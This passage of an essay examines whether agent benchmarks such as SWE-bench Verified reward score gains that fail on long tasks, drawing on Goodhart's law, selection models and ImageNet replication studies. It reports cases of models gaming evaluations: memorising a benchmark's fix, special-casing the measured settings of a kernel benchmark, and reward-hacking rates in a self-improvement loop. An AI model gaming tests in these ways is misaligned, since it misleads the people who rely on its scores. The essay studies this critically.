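# Does AI research reward benchmark scores that do not help on long tasks?

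## What agent benchmarks measure, and the charge against them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal, such as opening a file, running a program, reading the error and trying again. The software that supplies the tools and memory and controls the loop is called the harness (many papers write "scaffold"). Researchers and companies compare agents mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and publish the results on leaderboards, which rank models or agents by score.

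Most of these benchmarks use short tasks that a program can grade. Much of the work people want from agents is long and hard to grade, such as redesigning a large piece of software or completing a research project. Critics therefore accuse AI research of favouring methods that raise scores but do little to help agents with long tasks. Whether they are right depends first on what a score consists of.

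### One task, from bug report to leaderboard

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from the public history of twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users there report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Programmers respond with proposed code changes, called pull requests, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. A year later, 93 software developers screened a large sample of these tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests,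 and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks that became the standard version.

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function named kernS and got an error because the function used a variable before giving it a value. The issue contains a title, a few lines of code that reproduce the error, and the error message. An agent receives the issue and a copy of the SymPy code from before the repair, but it doesn't see the human repair or the tests.

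The next steps depend on the harness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, describes one in detail in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action per turn, sees the output, and gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. It has a command line and two tools for editing files. It has no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes all version history from after the date of the issue because that history includes the human repair. On the kernS task, an agent would probably find the function, reproduce the error with the user's own example, edit the code and run the example again. The edits in place at the end of the run form its patch.

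Grading takes no human judgement. A program restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on repaired code. Here, the test requires that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") equal 2*x/(x-1). The other tests, called pass-to-pass, passed both before and after the human repair, and they catch patches that break working code. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

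A nearly correct solution earns no credit. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, which formatted a certain heading wrongly when the user turned a setting on. Their model edited the correct function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. The solution failed a hidden test that turns the setting off, so the task counted as a failure, just as if the model had done nothing.

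The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified held 134 submissions with a verdict for each task. The weakest had resolved 2 of the 500 tasks and the strongest 396, or 79.2%. Each entry names its model, but the board ranks the model together with its harness, which can greatly affect the score. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that on a 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness that only looked up relevant files and 28.3% in a more elaborate one. The benchmark's maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" board, on which every model runs in the same minimal harness, to allow what SWE-bench calls an apples-to-apples comparison of models. Companies also announce scores that they measured themselves. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed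 a fresh run of the official board because the laboratories had not reported these numbers about their own models.

### Long tasks

The kernS bug is small, and so are most of the others. The developers who screened the tasks estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer. They put 39% under fifteen minutes, another 52% under an hour, and only three of the 500 over four hours (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). These estimates may be too low. When the AI evaluator METR had engineers repair four of the "under fifteen minutes" bugs, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Even so, few of the tasks would take a full working day.

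A long task is one that needs many steps, each depending on earlier ones, and usually hours or more of skilled human work. The research literature says "long-horizon", and often loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, separate three things that researchers run together:

- The horizon belongs to the task. It is the number of decisions or actions, one after another, between the start and the finish.
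- Context length belongs to the model. It is the amount of text the model can attend to at once.
- Long-term memory belongs to the whole system. It is the ability to use, at a later step or in a later session, information from an earlier one.

Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can let a model with a short context work on a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit something important. A model with a very long context may remember nothing from earlier sessions. An assistant that stores its user's preferences has a kind of long-term memory but may never be given a long task. A reader could easily confuse these properties in SWE-bench. Its codebases average 438,000 lines, so the agent has a lot to search, but the horizon is fairly short because the median human repair changes about fifteen lines, usually inside a single function.

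The failures that Chen and colleagues associate with long tasks also have little chance to occur during a quick repair. Agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal. Researchers track progress on long tasks using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. It has grown roughly exponentially over recent generations of models, though researchers dispute how well it predicts performance on work messier than the test tasks.

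### Where a score and an ability come apart

The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests score and what people want a system to do. The phrase draws on *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* by Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), which examined 200 papers on computer vision and language processing and found that researchers relied on a handful of measures, far fewer than someone building a product would need. For coding agents, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined such a gap directly. Four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches that the automatic grader had marked correct, and judged that they would not accept many of them. Maintainers care about things that passing tests do not establish, such as whether the next programmer can read the code.

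Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats it as a question about inferences from scores, which have the general form M(F) ∧ A → I. M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion drawn, and A is the set of assumptions needed to get from M(F) to I. Suppose the measurement is "resolved 396 of 500 tasks" and the conclusion is "this agent is a good software engineer". The assumptions include two that could be false even if the grader works perfectly. The first is that fixing well-described bugs resembles the rest of engineering, although an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and only 9% as feature requests. The second is that the code resembles what engineers work on elsewhere, although nearly half of the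 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites.

Goodhart's law, in the usual wording quoted by Hutchinson and colleagues, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". SWE-bench Verified is the most common example. Companies came to report their scores on it whenever they released a leading model. About eighteen months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why OpenAI had stopped doing so. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

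Goodhart's law applies when people aim at a measure, but public code gets into training data whether or not anyone is aiming at the score. A harness that its builders have tuned to these 500 tasks is a clearer example of the law, and Brand and Denain warn that such harnesses may not do as well on real coding work.

### Why the field relies on shared tests

Machine learning researchers tolerate these weaknesses because shared tests settle disputes that argument had left open. Orr and Kang (2024) recount an early example in *AI as a Sport*. Around 1960, Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method for recognising hand-printed characters was right 78.4% of the time. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, tried the same method on their own collection of 1,800 characters from 50 people and got 19.6%. Until then, laboratories had mostly tested their own methods on their own data, so nobody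 could say whose was better. Highleyman offered to mail the collection to anyone who would pay for copying and postage.

The practice became policy in the 1980s at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which had paid for many projects that made grand promises about AI and needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. In 1986 DARPA began a speech recognition programme whose manager, Charles Wayne, enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare shared collections of recorded speech, and judged success by performance on them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes one of these collections, TIMIT, which has about five hours of speech from 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, split into one part for training systems and another for testing them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World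 Benchmark* (2021) gives Fred Jelinek of IBM equal credit with Wayne for the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same data and the same score.

Wayne's scheme produced charts that pleased sponsors. It also made hill climbing possible, in which a researcher makes a small change to the system, checks the score, keeps the change if the score rose, and repeats the process the same afternoon. Much of the field's later progress came from this habit, which is also what critics of agent benchmarks object to. In the 2000s, Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for the best algorithm for recommending films. In 2012, a neural network's results on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, turned much of the field towards deep learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing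 score on a relevant benchmark.

An average score on test items estimates how well a system would do on new items of the same kind if the test items are independent of the system, drawn at random from the same source as the new items, and numerous enough. Users of TIMIT could check that the test items were independent of the system, because the training data came in the same package. Users of agent benchmarks usually cannot, because the models have trained on large parts of the public internet. A set of 500 screened bug reports from twelve projects is also not a random sample of the work that people will give to agents.

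### The charge as three claims

People often make the charge against benchmarks in one breath. It contains three claims, and each could be true without the next:

1. Some methods raise benchmark scores without helping on long tasks.
2. The field's rewards (publication, funding, adoption, and the choice of what to train on) favour such methods.
3. The field cannot tell when this happens.

Each part of the charge needs different evidence. Checking whether a method's gains carry over requires measuring them on both the benchmark and long tasks. Checking the rewards requires looking at which methods get published, funded and used, and whether better ones lost out to them. Checking detection requires known cases of gaming (raising a score by means that do not show the ability the test is meant to measure) and a count of how many the usual checks catch. One part of the charge could be true and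 another false. For example, useless methods might exist but customers might abandon them within months, or the rewards might be bad but everybody might know it.

Much of the evidence that critics bring shows only that a score is too high, which does not by itself prove any of the three claims. In the study that led it to drop SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of Django, so the score overstated what the model could work out. But the model may still have been better than its predecessor at long tasks, and if rival models had memorised about as much, the ranking could still be right. The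 episode also does not show a worse method taking money or attention from a better one. OpenAI's discovery of the problem is slight evidence against the claim that nobody can tell, although one detected case does not show how many went undetected.

The charge could also be true even if no benchmark scores were inflated. A method might make agents measurably better at fifteen-minute repairs and get published, yet not help at all on a project that takes a month.

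There are three positions on these claims. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks act as a selection environment, in which work that does not raise scores struggles to survive, whatever its later value. Defenders of benchmark competition reply that it corrects itself. They can cite *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which reports that in image recognition the ranking of models held up from one test to another even when the accuracy figures did not. Others blame the way people build the tests, and can cite OpenAI's recent *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had itself recommended, are broken.

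## The case that the field selects for scores

The first position is that AI research keeps whatever raises benchmark scores, and would do so even if every researcher were honest and wanted agents that could finish a month-long project. Long tasks are slow and expensive to grade, so researchers compare methods on short ones. They copy and extend the methods that score best and mostly forget the rest. If something raises scores on short tasks but is useless on long ones, the field still accumulates it.

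### Why researchers compare methods on short tasks

Developing a method means trying many variants and grading each one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that automates this process. One AI agent rewrites the code of another, tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. Testing a version took more resources than writing it. The main run went through 99 rewrites in eight days, or about two hours each. If each test had taken a month, the run would have lasted more than eight years.

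Long tasks are also hard to grade, however much money is spent on grading. A large program can be redesigned well in many ways, and experts may disagree about which is best. According to *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), benchmarks handle open-ended abilities by replacing ill-structured problems with well-structured stand-ins, and systems optimised on the stand-ins learn to succeed under those conditions. SWE-bench, for example, reduced software engineering to making hidden tests pass. Rising scores on the stand-ins can then give the impression that existing approaches need only more scale.

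Researchers may pay little attention to abilities that no benchmark measures well. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems still cannot keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark for this ability exists. That is a guess, and the causation could run the other way. The benchmark may be missing because every current system would fail it, which would make it little use for comparing them.

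### What the comparison keeps

A popular benchmark can become compulsory. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how reviewers criticize papers for omitting one dataset or not beating the best score on another, until researchers learn to choose the safe tests. Its example is GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks on which nearly everyone with a new language model reported results. Seven of the eight require judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. This suits the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, because it can compare the pieces directly. Dehghani and colleagues suspect that other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs.

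They also measured how much the choice of tasks matters by ranking 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. Six different models came top in at least one of the 70 sets, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed on the top three places. So the winner depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's makers picked, but only among a few front-runners, since the other 49 models never came first.

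Researchers also accumulate tricks for particular benchmarks. For example, they found that a model did much better on two of the GLUE tasks if it first trained on a third, and this became common practice. A new method that cannot use such tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it is better in itself. Teams that check their models against the test data more often gain a further advantage, which Dehghani and colleagues compare to buying more lottery tickets.

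### How much of a gain carries over

A method can raise a benchmark score through a trick that works only on that dataset, or through an improvement that might help everywhere, such as a better way of finding bugs. Most methods probably do some of both. A leaderboard shows only the total gain in score, not how much of it carries over to other tasks.

Suppose that G and H vary from method to method independently of each other, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The expected carried-over gain of a method whose score rose by s is then

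E[G | S = s] = s × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(H)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for the automatic scores that steer a language model's training.

If G has a standard deviation of 1 point and H has a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), so a method that gains 5 points has an expected carried-over gain of 1 point. If H has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), and the expected carried-over gain is 4 points. A reader of the leaderboard cannot tell which case applies, although gains of 5 points or more would be much rarer in the second case. About one method in 260,000 would gain that much, compared with one in 80 in the first case.

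The expected gain of 1 point is only an average. With the large H, about 13% of the methods that gain 5 points would have a negative G, meaning they make agents worse at everything else.

Selecting by score still works in this model, but slowly. A higher S always implies a higher expected G, so a researcher who knows nothing else should still pick the top scorer. But S is less reliable for ranking the methods near the top. With the large H, the correlation between S and G is 0.45 across all methods but only about 0.16 among those that gain more than 5 points. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that this correlation falls towards zero as the threshold rises. They call the effect benign because the methods above the threshold keep getting better on average, even though ranking them by S becomes less and less informative about G.

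Noise alone is therefore not enough to support the charge against benchmarks. A negative correlation between G and H could support it, because methods with a large test-specific gain would then tend to carry over badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the normal case with correlation. If C is the covariance of G and H, the fraction becomes (Var(G) + C) / (Var(G) + Var(H) + 2C). They assume that G varies more than H, which keeps the fraction positive. But in the example with the large H, the fraction turns negative once the correlation drops below −0.5. At −0.75, a gain of 5 points predicts a loss of 1.25 points on other tasks, and the field would do better to pick methods at random than by score.

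The other possibility is that H sometimes takes enormous values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when H follows a normal distribution, where such values almost never occur. Under a power law they are rare but do occur, and the score can become negatively correlated with the goal. The highest scores then come mostly from extreme values of H. For example, an agent that makes the grader pass everything would score 100% regardless of its ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true quality did not always rise with the score in its experiments, so well-behaved, independent noise cannot fully explain the results.

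### Where the effort goes

G and H should be negatively correlated if they compete for the same people and computers. A laboratory that wants five more points before a launch might gain a point a week by tuning the harness to the benchmark, but only a point every two months by working on planning for long projects. It would then tune the harness, and so would its rivals. Because the leaderboard counts points from both equally, effort moves to H whenever H takes fewer resources to raise than G.

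The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that it may therefore be better to reward the measurable task less strongly than one could, so that the others are not neglected.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, but the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that if the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the uncovered qualities, and under mild conditions it puts in less.

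The theorem guarantees some distortion, but it may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the test measures only one of them, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50. An agent that gives equal weight to the test score and to the total value of the work spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the other. The unmeasured quality falls by 37%, but the total value falls by only 5% because the measured quality improves.

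The proof also assumes that effort on one quality never improves another. This is the point in dispute for agent benchmarks. If practice on fifteen-minute repairs also makes an agent better at month-long projects, the effort is not wasted.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, suspects that laboratories shift their effort in this way. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever gave two possible explanations, and the one he called "more whimsical" was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

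In the first stage of training, developers use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they must decide which tasks to build. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing these tasks. As another explanation, he suggested that people inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations when choosing them, because they want the model to look good when they release it. "I think that is something that happens," he said, adding that it could explain a lot if models also generalise poorly.

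Patel then said he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so.

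Sutskever is well placed to know, but he was passing on what he had heard and was talking about the models of late 2025. His explanation also requires both that teams train models on tasks that resemble the tests and that models generalise poorly. If models generalised well, this training would produce G along with H, and the teams' choice of tasks would matter much less.

### Nobody has to intend it

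*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows selection for scores on a small scale. Three leading models wrote kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. In each round, a model revised the best kernel so far, and a test harness checked the result and timed it on a few settings. If the new kernel scored higher, it replaced the old one. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a setting that was not used in the search. The models were instructed to write code that worked for all settings, and nobody asked them to game the score.

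In 53 cases the winner beat the original kernel by at least 5% on the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new setting. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in all the measured settings. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for d = 2 and left a slow general one for other values. Its kernel scored about eight times as high as the original on the measured settings but ran 10% slower than the original when d was 3.

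Gallego judged two of the 16 failures harmless because the hardware was already near its limit. But four of the kernels that passed the final check contained special code for the new setting, which the task descriptions had disclosed by mistake. When Gallego removed the disclosure and ran those tasks again, the special code disappeared, but the overall pass rate hardly changed. The disclosure inflated the result only where the new setting called for different arithmetic. On one such task, GPT-5.5's kernel ran in the new setting at 2.3 times the original's speed with the disclosure and at 0.7 times without it.

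"Without an attacker" is true of the people involved and the search procedure, but less clearly true of the models, since Claude called the d = 2 route "the benchmark case" in its own note. The other 37 gains (70%) did carry over, some of them to very different settings.

Srikanth and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar loop. AIDE² selected agents on three varied families of tasks, using scores on data that the agents never saw, and accepted seven rewrites over the main run. The researchers then tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on long optimisation problems and one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. It beat the starting agent on all four, and matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking (gaming by the model itself while it works)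 fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop had not selected for this. Selection by score can evidently produce large gains that carry over to other tasks if the selection tasks are varied and the deciding score is hidden, but most leaderboards rank submissions on tests that everyone can study.

In both experiments a program did the selecting. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that whole scientific fields can work the same way. Statisticians have complained since the 1960s that studies in the behavioural sciences are too small, but across 44 reviews of published work, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not rise in six decades. Smaldino and McElreath's explanation is that small studies take less effort and produce more papers, so the people who run them get more jobs and train more students.

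They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. The laboratories study hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Effort prevents false positives but takes time:

- The chance that a laboratory reports a false hypothesis as true is W / (1 + (1 − W)e).
- The chance that it starts a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

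In the simulation, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and copies the one with the most credit for its publications. The copy keeps the original's habits, with occasional small random changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods to get ahead.

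When Smaldino and McElreath held W, the probability of detecting a true hypothesis, at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries increased. The simulation starts with an effort of 75, at which a laboratory reports 5% of false hypotheses as true and publishes about 0.08 papers per round, 36% of them wrong. At an effort of 1, it reports 67% of false hypotheses as true and publishes 0.68 papers per round, 88% of them wrong. The low-effort laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so the simulation copies it far more often.

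Replication did not stop effort from falling in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated field. They made some studies replications, and a laboratory lost 100 papers' worth of credit whenever one of its results failed to replicate. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and these had the most credit.

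*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error that had distorted one result, about how often laboratories choose to replicate. The conclusions still held, as Smaldino and McElreath's correction (2023) also states. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, found that reforms to publishing and funding can impede the decline.

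Parts of this apply to machine learning. Researchers copy successful groups, and repeating runs or testing on other tasks takes time that a rival can use to write another paper. But the simulation is about false claims, while benchmark scores are usually accurate. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun the test, so an invented score is easier to expose than a fluke in psychology. A test-specific gain is harder to expose, because rerunning the same benchmark reproduces H along with G. In this respect machine learning is worse off than the simulated field, where replication could sometimes catch a bad result.

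The simulation also leaves out customers. Credit comes only from publications and replications, and nobody uses a finding and discovers that it does not work. In contrast, engineers who adopt an agent method try it on their own projects, and companies that buy an agent can stop paying for it. Smaldino and McElreath say that the quality of scientists' work and the esteem of their peers may be enough to counteract the pressure to publish. Their simulation shows that good intentions alone do not protect against that pressure, but a simulation of this kind cannot measure how strong the other pressures are in AI research.

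### Ideas that do not raise scores

Lotfi and colleagues are more worried about ideas that do badly on tests, or that no test covers, than about methods that do well. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Some jaw bones, for instance, became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose, but only if someone preserves them in the meantime. Engineers developed graphics processors to draw images, and neural networks later depended on them.

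Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make such survival harder, because shared tests favour "hill-climbable" work. They quote Benjamin Recht, who describes machine learning as a "massively parallel genetic algorithm" that pursues goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores the others. An established method also has years of tuned settings, training recipes and software behind it, and researchers proposing a new method have to rebuild much of this just to make it comparable. Progress on shared tests also favours groups with more computing power and engineering staff, so the tests influence who can take part as well as what they work on.

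Their main historical example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival technique called the support vector machine did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field moved to it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech and text, in 1997. It attracted little attention for about a decade but later powered voice assistants. Researchers also tried neural methods for machine translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until faster computers, more data and better training methods arrived.

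These cases are evidence of delay, but they are weaker than they look because it is unclear how much of the delay the benchmarks caused. If neural networks needed hardware that did not yet exist, the benchmarks correctly showed which method worked better at the time, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that the shift to support vector machines was "locally rational". They also accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural translation.

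Two of the objections that Lotfi and colleagues answer bear on agents. One is that benchmark culture has been a great success, since it produced AlphaFold, GPT-4 and the rest of modern AI. They accept this but say that benchmarks "harvested more than" they planted. Competition could pick out neural networks only because a few researchers had kept working on them through decades of neglect. If the field now stops supporting such people, there will be fewer new methods to choose from.

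The other objection is that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, so the theory is impossible to refute. All the examples Lotfi and colleagues give eventually succeeded, and they concede that they cannot point to a lost idea. They compare the situation to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They add that researchers can observe the narrowing itself, and cite a study which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. But they allow that computing costs, the structure of the industry and agreement on what works may have contributed. Their reply justifies some precautions against losing ideas, but they do not estimate how many the field is losing, which they would need to do to support the charge against benchmarks.

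Their paper is also mainly about safety. They separate the question of whether machines can behave intelligently from whether they can do so while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe. On intelligence, they say, decades of experience have shown that benchmark scores track real progress, if imperfectly. Their warning concerns safety, where people must first agree on what counts as success. Most long tasks belong with the question about intelligence, since a program that crashes has failed by anyone's standard. But some goals of long tasks, such as a redesign that colleagues will find easy to maintain, depend on standards that people have to work out among themselves, so the warning applies to agents there too.

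## The case that benchmark competition corrects itself

Even Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmark scores have tracked real progress in machine intelligence. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* partly to work out how that was possible. In an essay about the book, he lists the usual complaints, that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, and writes that "all of this is true." Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data in a vault, but researchers put it on the internet and tested against it repeatedly. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," since they worked despite practices that should have kept them from working.

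His explanation is that a benchmark's ranking of models is useful, but its accuracy figures are not worth much. Accuracy varies a great deal even between similar datasets, while rankings mostly stay the same. If so, researchers who keep the highest-ranked methods will mostly keep the right ones, even if every published score is too high. This answers critics who have shown only that scores are inflated.

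### Old image classifiers, new pictures

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, whose standard version tests how well a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed on the same test images for years, and many suspected that they had tuned their models to the quirks of those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran many existing models on it.

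Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, a loss equal to about five years of progress, according to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. But the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had the most time to tune. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, the best models had the smallest drops.

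Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores on their new ImageNet test to slightly harder images. One version of the test used only images that at least 70% of annotators had matched to the category. On that version, the 13 best models scored 0.5 to 1 point lower than on the original test when allowed five guesses per image. None of the 13 moved more than one place in the ranking.

The new test still shared much with the old one, including its categories, photo source and labelling method. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, wanted a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but in little else. They chose 1,000 nouns outside ImageNet's categories, such as "cleats", and used captions to pick 1,000 images for each from a huge collection of web pictures. Nobody checked the labels, so many were wrong. A neural network could identify which of the two datasets an image came from with 97%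 accuracy.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, from scratch on the new data. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid tuning until the order they hoped for appeared.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best design on ImageNet, and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet on both. The designs' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

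This is impressive, but the nine designs span a decade, and some of the gaps between them are much larger than the usual gap between leaderboard rivals. When Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the designs on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. They also cite an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on smaller and older datasets but the rankings did not replicate cleanly.

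The choice of designs matters even more. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential ones, judging influence partly by whether the main software libraries included them, so engineers had already found all nine useful. A design that rose on the ImageNet leaderboard through tricks specific to ImageNet and was then ignored could not have been in the sample. The experiment shows that the designs the field kept worked well in general, but not how many of the winning methods in published papers did.

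### Why the rankings held

Every test score reveals a little about the test data, and after enough attempts a researcher can fit the test set by trial and error. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that limits this. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the submitter learns only that the attempt fell short. With a margin of one point, a leaderboard that climbs from 57% to 85% can announce at most 28 new scores, no matter how many models people submit. Blum and Hardt proved that the announced best score stays accurate.

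*Datasets* suggests that academic publishing works somewhat like the Ladder, because researchers publish only when they clearly beat earlier results. That can be only part of the explanation, because anyone who has downloaded the test data can see the exact score of every unpublished variant, and automated systems such as AIDE² can try a new variant every couple of hours.

Faulty test items also distort rankings less than scores, provided they affect all models alike. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and no agent can pass them. An agent that would solve 80% of sound tasks scores 56%, and one that would solve 70% scores 49%. Both scores are far too low, but the order is right. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute reports a proof that noisy labels do not prevent reliable ranking. When annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect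 just one label per item.

Memorised answers don't raise all models' scores equally. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth about six points on SWE-bench Verified, enough to reorder a close leaderboard if a rival had memorised none of them.

Another explanation is that later researchers filter out bad methods. In *Book*, a forum thread that jxmorris12 started about Hardt's book, a user called loveparade wrote that people try a method that abuses a benchmark, find that it fails on other or newer benchmarks, and don't build on it. The comment is anonymous and offers no data, but Hardt's account of CIFAR-10 gives an example of the mechanism. Researchers often tried designs on CIFAR-10's tiny images first, then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet, where a design that had merely exploited quirks of CIFAR-10 would have failed.

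Trying methods in many places can filter out much of the gain that is specific to one test. In the earlier example, where the test-specific part of a gain had twice the standard deviation of the part that carries over, a method that gained 5 points on one test had an expected carried-over gain of 1 point. If the method averages a 5-point gain over n tests whose specific parts are independent, the expected carried-over gain is 5 / (1 + 4/n), or about 1.7 points for two tests and 3.6 for ten.

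This filter works only if the tests have different quirks. If all ten use short, automatically graded tasks, a method that is good only at such tasks will pass every one. It can be filtered out only when somebody tries it on a long project and can tell that it failed.

Competition can also revive a neglected idea, which bears on the worry that benchmarks lead researchers to abandon ideas too early. By 1998, researchers had proposed matrix factorisation for film recommendations, a technique that summarises each viewer and each film as a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from those. According to *Datasets*, its advantage over the usual approach became apparent only with the Netflix Prize, which began in 2006 and had a public leaderboard and a dataset that everyone trusted. The correction can take many years, though. The same chapter notes that for neural networks and support vector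 machines, it came only with newer benchmarks such as ImageNet.

### How small gains compound

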